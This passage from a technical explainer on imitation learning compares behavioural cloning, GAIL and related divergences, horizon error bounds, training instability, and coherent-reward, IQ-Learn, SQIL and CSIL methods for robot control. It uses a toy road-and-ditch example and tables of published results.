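3. Improve the policy by one step of reinforcement learning, with −ln D as the reward. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one step.
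4. Repeat.

The clone that swerves 5% of the time and never climbs spends 65.5% of its normalised occupancy on (road, keep), where the expert spends 100%, so the best discriminator gives D = 0.655/1.655 = 0.40 and a reward of 0.93. Swerving and staying in the ditch have D = 1 and a reward of 0. Climbing also earns 0, because the expert never climbs, but it returns the car to the road, where it can earn 0.93 per step again. Reinforcement learning can therefore discover climbing without a demonstration. This works only because the car falls into the ditch during training. A learner that always chose keep on the road would match the expert perfectly, and the objective would then not depend on what it would do in the ditch.

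#### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with experts trained by reinforcement learning and demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. These are some of the average scores:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
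| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL did best where cloning had very little data. Feature matching reached about half of the expert's score on Humanoid and did worse than random actions on Ant. On Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, cloning usually needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Ho and Ermon set the weight of the theorem's entropy term to zero on every task except Reacher, so the term had little effect on the results.

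GAIL used few demonstrations but many steps in the environment. It took 25 million steps for tasks such as Hopper and 75 million for Humanoid, roughly as many as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. A physical robot acting 20 times a second would take about two weeks to complete 25 million steps.

### Other divergences

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is one of the f-divergences, which have the form Σ ρ_E f(ρ/ρ_E) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The forward KL divergence comes from f(u) = −ln u, the reverse from f(u) = u ln u, and total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences, from f(u) = |u − 1|/2. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) gives the regulariser for each f-divergence. The regulariser has f\*(c) − c in place of g(c), where f\* is the conjugate of f, and the same cancellation as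 before leaves the f-divergence.

The next table lists several of these distances for the three clones from the road example, which all have the same cloning loss of 0.051.

| Probability of climbing | Total variation | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.423 | 0.138 | 3.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.033 | 0.43 |

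Each distance ranks the clones in order of the return they lose. The reverse KL divergence can't rank them because all three sometimes swerve, which makes it infinite for each.

The choice of divergence determines how the learner turns the discriminator's output into a reward. Let ℓ = ln(ρ_E/ρ) be the log-ratio of the expert's visits to the learner's. GAIL's reward is ln(1 + e^ℓ). Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, uses ℓ as the reward, which corresponds to the reverse KL divergence.

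For the forward direction, the saddle-point argument gives the reward e^ℓ. This reward seems to provide a training signal, because a policy step changes the visits while the reward stays fixed. For the clone that never climbs, the fixed reward is 1.53 for keeping and 0 for everything else. Ghasemipour and colleagues reject e^ℓ because its average over the learner's visits is always 1, which they take to mean that it provides no training signal. They propose −ℓe^ℓ instead, in a method called FAIRL. The average of this reward equals minus the forward divergence, but when held fixed for the same clone, the reward is −0.65 for keeping and 0 for everything else, so the next policy step would move the car towards the ditch. The reward increases with the expert's share of visits only where the learner visits a pair more than e ≈ 2.7 times as often as the expert.

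FAIRL nevertheless did well in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. On Hopper the scores were 1,435, 3,393 and 3,379. They conclude that adversarial methods outperform cloning because they match the expert's states, and not because of the direction of the KL divergence. State matching is a plausible explanation, and DAgger, which also corrects the mismatch in states, reached similar scores. But both adversarial methods also trained in the environment and cloning didn't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra experience. If FAIRL doesn't reliably follow the forward divergence, the evidence about direction is even weaker.

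The direction of the divergence should matter more when experts solve a task in several different ways. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue for the reverse divergence in this case, since imitating any one of them is often enough. They report that cloning and GAIL often blend the experts' solutions.

### How the errors scale with the horizon

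Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compare cloning and matching in theory. Their argument for cloning follows the error through three stages:

- The total variation between the two policies' state occupancies is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average error in the clone's actions.
- Adding the action errors themselves, the total variation between the state-action occupancies is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that average.
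- The gap in return is at most 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation between the state-action occupancies, where R_max is the largest absolute reward.

Cloning controls only the action error, so its bound includes both factors of 1/(1 − γ). If the cloning loss, measured as a KL divergence, is ε, then

expert's return − clone's return ≤ 2√2 R_max √ε/(1 − γ)².

A method that directly minimizes the distance between occupancy measures needs only the final stage. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence is ε, the bound is 2√2 R_max √ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the two bounds differ by a factor of 100 for the same ε.

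Neither bound is very informative in the road example, where no policy can lose more than 10 and the three clones lose at most 3.1. The cloning bound is about 64, and the matching bound for the clone that never climbs is 10.5.

The cloning bound can also be improved. The forward KL divergence between the full occupancy measures is at most the cloning loss divided by 1 − γ. Applying Pinsker's inequality to this gives a gap of at most √2 R_max √ε/(1 − γ)^1.5, which is 10.1 here. Xu and colleagues describe their quadratic dependence as tight and give an example in which only one of the expert's decisions matters. But the loss in that example shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, so the gap grows as √ε/(1 − γ)^1.5. Cloning still scales worse than matching for equal ε, but by less than in the published bounds.

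In experiments with three demonstrations per task, Xu and colleagues found that cloning fell behind GAIL as the discount factor rose. Cloning was competitive when it had many demonstrations.

#### Equal errors are not equally easy to reach

The comparison assumes that each method achieves the same ε in its own measure, and Xu and colleagues say it does not mean that GAIL is better overall. Behavioural cloning can reduce its loss by fitting labelled examples, whereas a matching method also has to estimate how the expert distributes its time over states and find a policy that reproduces this distribution.

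Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, raise two objections to Xu and colleagues' analysis of GAIL. It implicitly assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities, which in practice means running the policy in the environment many times. Its error bound also falls only as 1/√N with the amount of expert data N, while the bound for cloning a deterministic expert falls as 1/N. If we ignore constants and the complexity of the networks, matching has the smaller bound only when N is below 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 state-action pairs at γ = 0.99.

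Knowing the transitions has a limited benefit too. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues prove that when there are at least three states, no algorithm can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than H^(3/2)/N, even if it knows the transitions. MIMIC-MD already achieves this dependence on the horizon. Foster and colleagues showed that plain cloning can achieve linear growth in the horizon when the expert is deterministic and the policy shares parameters across time steps. The theory therefore supports matching mainly when demonstrations are scarce, tasks are long and the learner can easily practice in the environment.

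Xu and colleagues show that a simpler class of discriminators generalises better from few demonstrations, but a class that is too simple misses real differences between the policy and the expert. For example, a discriminator that can only output constants would rate every policy as a perfect match. In their experiments, a moderate penalty on the discriminator's gradients worked better than a very strong one or none.

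### Instability in training

The theorem assumes an optimal cost and an optimal policy, but during training two neural networks keep changing in response to each other. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a common failure in which the discriminator classifies some poor actions as the expert's with too much confidence. GAIL's reward has no upper limit, so these actions receive very large rewards and the policy shifts abruptly towards them. One remedy is to cap the reward.

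Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest study of such details, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, varying more than 50 design choices and training over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Observation scaling often mattered much more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm, and the best scaling depended on the task. When the discriminator had no regulariser, its best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. On the four easiest tasks, though, a well-tuned system did very well without one.

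Orsini and colleagues also found that some apparent imitation came from an incentive to prolong episodes. GAIL's reward is always positive, so an agent can collect more of it just by making the episode last longer. In five of the ten tasks, good behaviour also makes episodes longer, since an episode ends if the robot falls over or drops the pen. GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks, but its advantage disappeared when they removed the incentive by adding an artificial state that continues after an episode ends. Some early successes may therefore have come partly from this incentive.

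AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, while GAIL's worked best with demonstrations from people. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded. The people chose when to stop, but the agents had to act for exactly 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. A bounded divergence limits the penalty for that mismatch. This evidence comes from only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail.

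Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would make GAIL much faster. Orsini and colleagues found little overall gain, because the untrained discriminator and value network quickly degraded the cloned policy. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of algorithms under the same conditions, and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods.

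More recent work has not settled the matter. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, report that the non-adversarial alternatives have had mixed results, and that adversarial methods often do as well or better. They trace part of the instability to the formula that turns the log-ratio ℓ into a reward. At ℓ = −2, a level they associate with nearly random behaviour, GAIL still pays 18% of what it pays for a perfect match. Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose 200 formulas and tested each by training an agent with it on a small arcade game. The winner is

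½ · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1),

which stays between 0 and 1 and pays less than 1% of the perfect-match reward at ℓ = −2. On the game used for the search, it improved scores by 12.5% over GAIL, and it also did better on most measures in games and robot simulations that the search had not used. FAIRL did poorly in these tests, as it had in Orsini and colleagues' study. Both groups blame the exponential in its reward, but the reward's wrong direction near a match may have contributed.

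The new formula does not correspond to any f-divergence, so it lacks the guarantee that an f-divergence provides. It also beat GAIL with only three of five methods of regularising the discriminator, which suggests that the reward formula is only part of the problem. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons of cloning and adversarial imitation in controlled trajectory-learning settings remain limited.

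## The reward implied by a cloned policy

Adversarial methods learn their reward by training a second network against the policy, which causes much of their instability. If the expert is soft-optimal, its action probabilities depend on how much better each action is than the alternatives, so a reward can be derived more simply from the log-probabilities of a cloned policy.

### Inverting the soft-optimal policy

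Soft reinforcement learning turns a reward into the policy p(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α). Suppose that q, the cloned policy, has exactly this form. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q(s,a) = α ln(q(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s).

By definition, Q(s,a) is also r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′). Equating the two and solving for the log-ratio gives

α ln(q(a|s)/p(a|s)) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s).

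This is Theorem 1 of Watson and colleagues. The right side is the true reward after potential shaping, with V as the potential, so it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The left side is the coherent reward, which we can compute from only the clone and the baseline.

The equation holds for the driver with reward A, who keeps and climbs 71% of the time at α = 1. The driver's soft values are 6.48 on the road and 5.48 in the ditch. On the road, the right side is 1 + 0.9 × 6.48 − 6.48 = 0.35 for keeping and 1 + 0.9 × 5.48 − 6.48 = −0.55 for swerving. The left side gives the same values up to rounding, ln(0.71/0.5) and ln(0.29/0.5). In the ditch, the reward is 0.35 for climbing and −0.55 for staying, so the coherent reward is reward B lowered by 0.55 everywhere.

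An agent that ignored the future would also behave like the expert under this reward, because the shaping already includes all later consequences in the current step's reward. Cao and colleagues make the related point that methods that set action probabilities proportional to the exponential of the reward implicitly treat the expert as short-sighted.

### Three premises

The theorem needs the following to hold:

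1. The expert is soft-optimal for the true reward, at a known temperature α.
2. The clone has the expert's action probabilities in every state.
3. The transitions and the discount factor stay as they were during the demonstrations.

The value of α matters least among the difficulties. Changing it rescales the whole reward, and the reward's size affects the learner only relative to the later temperature. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, report that people usually choose α to set the reward's scale.

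Soft optimality is a stronger assumption. Demonstrations from a single environment can't refute it, because any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, but that reward may not be the true one. A soft-optimal expert makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A person whose hand slips on 5% of steps slips just as often whether the true penalty for swerving is 0.9 or 9, and the coherent reward for swerving is −2.30 in both cases. Habits cause a similar problem. If a driver nearly always passes obstacles on the left, the coherent reward heavily penalises passing on the right, even if both sides are equally good.

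When the ditch fills with mud, the third premise fails, and the coherent reward leads an ordinary optimiser to keep trying to climb out, as reward B did. A new discount factor γ′ also leaves an extra reward of (γ − γ′) times the expected value of the next state, so an impatient learner is still rewarded for behaving as patiently as the expert did.

Watson and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that demonstrations from a second environment, which would reveal the true reward, are often unavailable when someone is teaching one robot one task. That seems reasonable if the robot stays in the environment where it was taught.

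The second premise fails in almost every application, since the clone is trained only on states the expert visited. Scherer and colleagues found that it can fail even in those states. They trained a small network to predict corrections to a larger model's actions, and the resulting coherent reward was poor. They attribute this to such a network learning the larger model's errors rather than the expert's behaviour.

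### Why the temperature has to fall

One objection is that a reward built from the clone must favour the clone, so optimising that reward should not improve the policy.

At temperature α, further training on the coherent reward can't improve the clone. This reward is the case v = 0 of the formula from Cao and colleagues, so the clone is already soft-optimal for it. At every step, the clone's reward of α ln(q/p) is exactly cancelled by the penalty for departing from the baseline. The road and the ditch therefore both have value zero, and more training would not teach the car to climb out of the ditch.

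Watson and colleagues therefore optimise the reward at a lower temperature β. The learner's policy π maximises

E Σₜ γᵗ [α ln(q(aₜ|sₜ)/p(aₜ|sₜ)) − β ln(π(aₜ|sₜ)/p(aₜ|sₜ))].

For a single decision with no later consequences, the solution is proportional to p(q/p)^(α/β), which exaggerates the clone's preferences when β < α. With two actions and a uniform baseline, halving the temperature (β = α/2) turns a 95% preference into 99.7%. At β = 0, the learner is an ordinary optimiser.

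Lowering the temperature treats some of the expert's randomness as error. That is reasonable for a driver whose hand slips, but not for a guard who checks the left door 55% of the time and the right door 45% to be unpredictable. An ordinary optimiser given this guard's coherent reward would always check the left door. The lower temperature is meant to let rewards on the road influence decisions in the ditch, where the clone has no data, but it also sharpens the policy on the road.

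The objective can also be split into two divergences. Since

α ln(q/p) − β ln(π/p) = −α ln(π/q) + (α − β) ln(π/p),

the learner pays α KL(π‖q) for leaving the clone and earns (α − β) KL(π‖p) for acting unlike the baseline. (Watson and colleagues print the second coefficient as 1 − β/α, which is right only if α = 1.) A learner can collect the bonus cheaply only where the clone itself differs from the baseline, and this draws it towards the demonstrated states.

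In their experiments with neural networks, Watson and colleagues measure the penalty from the clone instead of the baseline, because the uniform baseline made the policies diverge. The condition on β then changes, because

α ln(q/p) − β ln(π/q) = (α + β) ln(q/p) − β ln(π/p).

This is the original problem with α + β in place of α. The learner's temperature is now always lower than the reward's, so β no longer has to be below α.

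### From the road to the ditch

For the clone that swerves on 5% of steps, with α = 1 and a uniform baseline, the reward on the road is ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64 for keeping and ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.30 for swerving. The reward in the ditch depends on what the clone does there, where it has no data. The next table compares a clone that reverts to the baseline in the ditch with one that happens to stay 90% of the time. The returns are for ordinary reinforcement learning (β = 0).

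| Behaviour | Reward per step, clone reverts | Return | Reward per step, clone stays 90% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the road forever | 0.64 | 6.42 | 0.64 | 6.42 |
| Stay in the ditch forever | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 5.88 |
| Climb out, then keep | 0, then 0.64 | 5.78 | −1.61, then 0.64 | 4.17 |

If the clone reverts, both actions in the ditch give zero reward, but climbing leads back to a place where the car gets a reward of 0.64 per step, so the learner discovers climbing without a demonstration of it. If the clone extrapolates to 90% "stay", the learner gets 0.59 per step for sitting in the ditch, so it stays there. Staying becomes the better choice when the clone's probability of staying reaches about 81%.

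Intermediate temperatures give intermediate policies. These are the soft-optimal ones for the clone that reverts:

| β | Probability of swerving | Probability of climbing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.12% | 70% |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 99.7% |

The first row is the clone itself, so a temperature only slightly below α hardly helps in the ditch.

In the ditch, the reward is no longer a shaped version of the true one. An expert who climbs 95% of the time there would have a coherent reward of 0.64 for climbing and −2.30 for staying, whereas the clone's reward is zero for both. Zero is a guess, but it works because the clone's average reward in a state is α KL(q‖p), which is never negative, so familiar states give at least as much reward on average as unfamiliar ones. The more decisive the expert was in a familiar state, the more strongly the reward draws the learner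 to it. A clone of the coin-tossing driver would get zero reward everywhere and have no reason to leave the ditch.

Watson and colleagues intend the reward to be at least zero for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in demonstrated states, and zero in all other states. But an action earns a positive reward only if the clone chooses it more often than the baseline does, so a rare demonstrated action still earns a negative one. Because the reward is zero in all unfamiliar states, it doesn't distinguish safe ones from dangerous ones, and the learner may pass through either on its way back to the demonstrated states.

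### Networks that revert to the baseline

With a finite table of states, it is easy to use the expert's action frequencies where there are data and revert to the baseline elsewhere. A neural network does not revert to the baseline automatically. The usual policy network for continuous actions outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve, then squashes the result into the allowed range with the tanh function. Away from the data, its outputs depend on how the network extrapolates, and Watson and colleagues found that they typically collapse to the limits of the action range. The coherent reward would then strongly favour extreme actions, such as full throttle, in states that the demonstrations never covered.

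The remedy uses an idea from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. For each action dimension, the last layer computes a number z = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a vector of features and the weights w are random, with mean μ and covariance Σ. So z has mean μ·φ(s) and variance φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s), and the action is tanh(z). Training starts from a prior distribution over w that matches the baseline.

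The features come from periodic functions. Suppose a pair of features is cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), where x is an internal summary of the state. For two states with summaries x and x′, multiplying matching features and adding gives

cos(ω·x) cos(ω·x′) + sin(ω·x) sin(ω·x′) = cos(ω·(x − x′)),

which depends only on the difference between x and x′. Averaging over many frequencies ω drawn from a standard bell curve gives exp(−|x − x′|²/2). This is 1 for identical summaries, 0.14 at a distance of 2 and 0.0003 at a distance of 4. It measures how far evidence about one state affects the prediction in another. Near the demonstrations, training narrows the action distribution around the expert's actions. Far from them, the prediction stays close to the prior. Features that grow with distance, as those of most networks do, would instead make the prediction more extreme.

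Watson and colleagues call their architecture HetStat, short for "heteroscedastic stationary". A process is stationary if its statistics don't depend on location, and heteroscedastic means that the variance can differ between states. For simulated walking robots, the summary x has 12 numbers and the periodic layer has 256 units. They keep x small because distances become less meaningful in many dimensions. In the theory, the frequencies are fixed random draws, but Watson and colleagues train them too because fixed frequencies fitted the demonstrations less well.

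The reversion is therefore only approximate. It also depends on the learned summary. If the network gives an unfamiliar state nearly the same x as a familiar one, the clone will be just as confident in the unfamiliar state.

To correct what remains, Watson and colleagues keep adjusting the reward during practice. They raise it on the demonstrations and lower it on the learner's experience, where they replace r with r − 1 + e^(−r), which can't be negative. If α = 1 and the actions come from the clone, the average of this quantity is KL(q‖p), so lowering it pushes the clone towards the baseline in the states that the learner visits. Removing this step did the most harm when there were few demonstrations. However, adjusting the reward means that it changes during practice, which reading it off a fixed clone was supposed to avoid.

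### Regularised cloning and the adversarial game

Theorem 2 of Watson and colleagues connects the regularised clone to the game between reward and policy. In that game, the reward maximises and the policy minimises

E_E[r] − E_π[r − β ln(π/p)],

where E_E averages over the expert's visits and E_π over the learner's. Now use the coherent reward for r and the clone itself for π. The expression becomes

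α {E_E[ln q] − λ E_q[KL(q‖p)] − E_E[ln p]}, with λ = 1 − β/α.

The first term is the cloning objective, and the last is a constant. The published statement gives the constant the opposite sign from the proof, but this affects nothing. The middle term penalises the clone for differing from the baseline in the states the clone itself reaches. Measuring it would require running the clone in the environment, so the theorem replaces it with the KL divergence between the trained and prior distributions of the network's weights. Actions depend on the weights, so the action distributions in any state can't diverge by more than the weight distributions do. The resulting lower bound can be computed without the environment, and cloning with a penalty on the weights maximises it.

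In the road example, a clone that stays 90% of the time when it is in the ditch has a divergence of 0.37 from the baseline there. No demonstration supports this preference for staying, so a penalty on the divergence removes it. On the road, where the expert always keeps, maximising ln q(keep) − λ KL(q‖p) with λ = 0.36 gives a clone that keeps 95% of the time. Without the penalty, the clone's probability of keeping would tend towards 100%, and the reward for swerving would tend towards minus infinity.

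The theorem's lower bound on the expression above does not guarantee a lower bound on the value of the game. In the game, the policy is the best response to the reward, and the clone is that best response only if β = α, where λ = 0 and the penalty disappears. At any lower β, some other policy does better against the reward, so the value of the game is lower than the expression and may fall below the bound. Watson and colleagues present the theorem as a reason to expect useful shaping, and say the tightness of the bound is difficult to assess. In practice, they stopped training early instead of tuning λ.

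### Learning Q and reading off the reward

The coherent reward starts from a policy. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from a Q-function and read both the policy and the reward from it. With temperature 1 and a plain entropy bonus,

V(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q(s,a),

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)),

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The last line is the soft Bellman equation solved for the reward. That equation has exactly one solution, so each reward corresponds to one Q-function and vice versa. Ho and Ermon's problem requires a search for the best policy under each candidate reward, but here the second line gives that policy immediately. What remains is a maximisation over Q alone. With a squared penalty of strength c on the reward, and normalised occupancy measures, the objective is

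E_E[r − c r²] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)].

Garg and colleagues prove that the corresponding game has a single saddle point if Q can be any function.

The objective of inverse soft Q-learning is close to that of behaviour cloning. Averaging V(s) − γV(s′) over the expert's visits gives (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)], because all the later values cancel. The terms other than the penalty therefore add up to E_E[Q(s,a) − V(s)], which is the average log-probability of the expert's actions, so without the penalty the method is behaviour cloning. The penalty favours a clone whose implied rewards are small, and since these rewards involve the next state's value, it adds information about the transitions.

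The coherent reward and the IQ-Learn reward differ by potential shaping and a constant. A policy determines the differences between the Q-values in each state but does not determine V. The coherent reward uses V = 0, while IQ-Learn sets V to keep the rewards small. Computing the IQ-Learn reward also requires a next state, either observed or simulated.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a 100-step episode. Half the time, chance sends the agent to a state missing from the single demonstration, where one action leads back to the demonstrated path. Cloning scored 54, while IQ-Learn, which could practise in the environment, scored the maximum of 100. They compare this recovery to a car returning to its lane after a small mistake. In a harder test on the simulated Humanoid, also with one demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the expert.

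Garg and colleagues also report that the recovered rewards agree with the true ones, with a correlation over whole episodes of 0.99 on Hopper, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on the video game Pong. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because potential shaping changes the discounted returns of all episodes with the same start by the same amount, so comparing totals can't distinguish the true reward from a shaped one. On Hopper, better behaviour also means longer episodes, so almost any positive reward would correlate with the true one. They acknowledge that their rewards depend on the transitions and don't transfer easily to a new environment.

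With continuous actions the sum in V is intractable, so IQ-Learn must train a separate policy alongside Q. Watson and colleagues question whether the method is non-adversarial, because it still derives from the game between reward and policy. They add that its code for continuous actions has to shape the implicit reward with samples from the learner's own practice, which makes it fairly similar to GAIL. They couldn't reproduce the Humanoid result reliably, even with the original code. To reproduce other results from few demonstrations, they had to evaluate V at the expert's states instead of the starting states, as the original code does. In their harder tests, the learned policy drifted away from the expert's actions.

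### Fixed labels instead of a learned reward

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, avoid learning a reward at all. Their method, soft Q imitation learning, works as follows:

1. Store the demonstrations in a memory, each step labelled with a reward of 1.
2. Let the learner act, and store its own steps with a reward of 0.
3. Update Q by soft Q-learning on batches that are half demonstrations and half the learner's own steps.
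4. Repeat from step 2.

SQIL's labels of 1 and 0 follow from the same kind of objective. On the demonstrations, IQ-Learn's terms r − c r² equal −c(r − 1/(2c))² plus a constant, so maximising them fits the implied reward to 1/(2c), which is 1 if c = ½. A squared penalty on the learner's own steps fits the implied reward to 0 there. Reddy and colleagues derived SQIL in this way from an earlier form of regularised cloning, two years before IQ-Learn. SQIL omits only the term for the value of the starting state, and in their tests leaving it out helped.

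One of those tests scales up the road-and-ditch example to a car-racing game with camera images. The learner's car starts sideways, a position that never occurs in the demonstrations.

| Method | Car starts sideways | Usual start |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −45 | 698 |
| GAIL | −97 | −66 |
| SQIL | 375 | 704 |
| Expert | 480 | 704 |

The clone tended to drive straight onto the grass, while SQIL learned to make a tight turn back to the track and then drive as the expert did. In a lunar-landing game with an unfamiliar starting position, SQIL succeeded in 89% of episodes. This fell to 12% when it couldn't use its own experience and to 41% when γ = 0 removed the link between successive states. Both results support the view that SQIL's success depends more on practice and information about transitions than on the exact reward.

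SQIL's labels also implicitly define a discriminator. When the learner keeps to the road, its steps get the label 0, while identical demonstrated steps get 1. With equal sampling, the average label of a state-action pair is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ), which is the probability an optimal classifier would assign to the pair having come from the expert. For the clone that swerves 5% of the time and never climbs, this average is 0.60 for keeping to the road and 0 for everything else. As the learner improves, the average for keeping to the road falls towards ½.

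Garg and colleagues object that, with such a moving target, SQIL has no fixed point to converge to. Reddy and colleagues did not prove that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy measure, and in general it doesn't. Suppose the learner matched the driver who keeps and climbs 71% of the time, and the memory held only steps from this matching policy. The average label would then be ½ for all four state-action pairs. The soft-optimal policy under a constant reward is uniform, so further training would pull the learner away from the expert. A real memory also holds older and worse behaviour, which delays the problem. Reddy and colleagues saw no loss of performance if they stopped training once the error in Q reached its minimum.

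## Fine-tuning robot policies with their own implicit reward

When a robot starts fine-tuning a cloned policy with reinforcement learning, its success rate often drops sharply and takes a long time to recover, which researchers call unlearning. Cloning then saves the robot little practice, even if the clone imitates the expert fairly well. The coherent reward offers a way to avoid this, because the cloned policy is already soft-optimal for that reward.

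### Why good clones get worse

Robot learning often uses actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates Q(s,a). Training alternates between improving the critic's estimates and shifting the policy towards actions with high estimates. When fine-tuning begins, the policy is good but the critic's estimates are random.

With a uniform baseline and temperature β, each update moves the policy a small step toward probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/β), a formula that doesn't include the clone. Suppose the clone stays on the road 95% of the time, and the untrained critic rates swerving 0.1 higher than staying on it. At β = 0.1, the updates move the policy toward swerving 73% of the time. Correcting the critic's error takes experience, and the policy may have got much worse by then.

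A reward network that starts out random does the same damage. In *OLLIE*, Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024) tested this with GAIL, whose reward comes from a discriminator. They pretrained policies with several offline methods, and in each case performance fell at first during fine-tuning. They then ran each pretrained policy for more than 100 episodes and trained the discriminator on the results before fine-tuning. This largely removed the initial fall, which is good evidence that the untrained discriminator had caused it. But more than 100 extra episodes is a lot if the aim is to reduce practice.

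### The CSIL algorithm

Watson and colleagues built an algorithm around the coherent reward, called coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL). It has four steps:

1. Clone the expert's demonstrations with a network that reverts to the baseline in unfamiliar states. Call the result q.
2. Freeze the reward r(s,a) = α ln(q(a|s)/p(a|s)), where p is uniform.
3. Pretrain the critic on the demonstrations, fitting Q(s,a) to r(s,a) + γQ(s′,a′), where (s′,a′) is the next pair that the expert recorded.
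4. Let the robot practise. Update the critic on a mixture of demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and update the policy π to maximise Q(s,a) − β ln(π(a|s)/q(a|s)), averaged over its own actions.

(In their neural network experiments, they also kept adjusting the reward during step 4.)

Longer training in the first step makes the clone more accurate but also more certain of its actions, and a clone that is too certain explores too little to improve. Watson and colleagues therefore had to retune the length of training when the number of demonstrations or the size of the action space changed a lot.

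In theory, the third step is unnecessary, because α ln(q/p) is also the clone's soft Q-function at temperature α. In practice, this formula proved too inflexible once the policy began to change, so the method trains a separate critic network. The demonstrations contain only the expert's actions, so pretraining gives the critic little information about other actions. To compensate, the method also penalises the slope of Q with respect to the action at each demonstrated action. If the critic is flat there, it doesn't push the first policy updates away from the expert, though a flat point could be a minimum as well as a maximum. The slope penalty made learning faster and steadier on several tasks, but the simulated four-legged Ant did better without it. Pretraining the critic helped only slightly.

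#### Why the penalty uses the clone

With a uniform baseline the policies diverged, so step 4 penalises distance from the clone instead. Each update then moves the policy toward probabilities proportional to q(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β). If the critic rates all actions equally, this target is the clone itself, whereas a uniform baseline would make them equally likely. If the critic rates swerving 0.1 too high, the car from the earlier example swerves 12.5% of the time, compared with 73% under the uniform baseline. This protection is limited, since an error of 0.4 would still raise the figure to 74%.

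The change reduces exploration only a little in unfamiliar states, where it matters most. The cloned policy is close to uniform in those states, so the penalty works like the usual bonus for acting randomly.

Watson and colleagues also tested whether the cloned start and the penalty were enough without the coherent reward. They added both to IQ-Learn and to a related method, proximal point imitation learning (PPIL). Both methods then started at a higher level but remained unstable on the harder tasks, even with the same network architecture as CSIL. This suggests that the reward is important, though IQ-Learn and PPIL also train their critics differently from CSIL.

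### Tasks that end on success

Many robot tasks end when the robot succeeds, for instance when a peg is in its hole. The coherent reward is usually positive for expert-like actions, so the robot can collect more reward by not finishing. Suppose it receives 0.64 per step for acting like the expert, with γ = 0.9. Hovering just short of success forever gives a return of 6.4, while finishing gives one last 0.64. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes these returns to −3.6 and −0.36, which makes finishing the better choice.

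Because episodes here can end, subtracting a constant from the reward favours short ones, which adds information about the task that was not in the clone. In a task that never ends, the subtraction would lower every policy's return equally and leave their ranking unchanged. To find a suitable constant, Watson and colleagues set a minimum variance for the clone's actions. This limits the probability density, so the reward has a maximum, which they subtract.

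Watson and colleagues also tried replacing the coherent reward with a constant −1 per step. This was enough for lifting a cube but not for fitting a square nut onto a peg. A constant +1 was enough for the one-legged Hopper, whose episodes end when it falls, but not for Walker2d. Some of the success on simple tasks therefore comes from the way episodes end, an effect they credit to a 2019 paper by Ilya Kostrikov and others.

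### The 2023 experiments

Watson and colleagues ran their cleanest test on a small grid with one starting state, one goal and one forbidden state. Every method knew the transition probabilities and trained without wind. The researchers then added random gusts and measured each method's return without further training.

| Method | No wind | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.237 | 0.052 |
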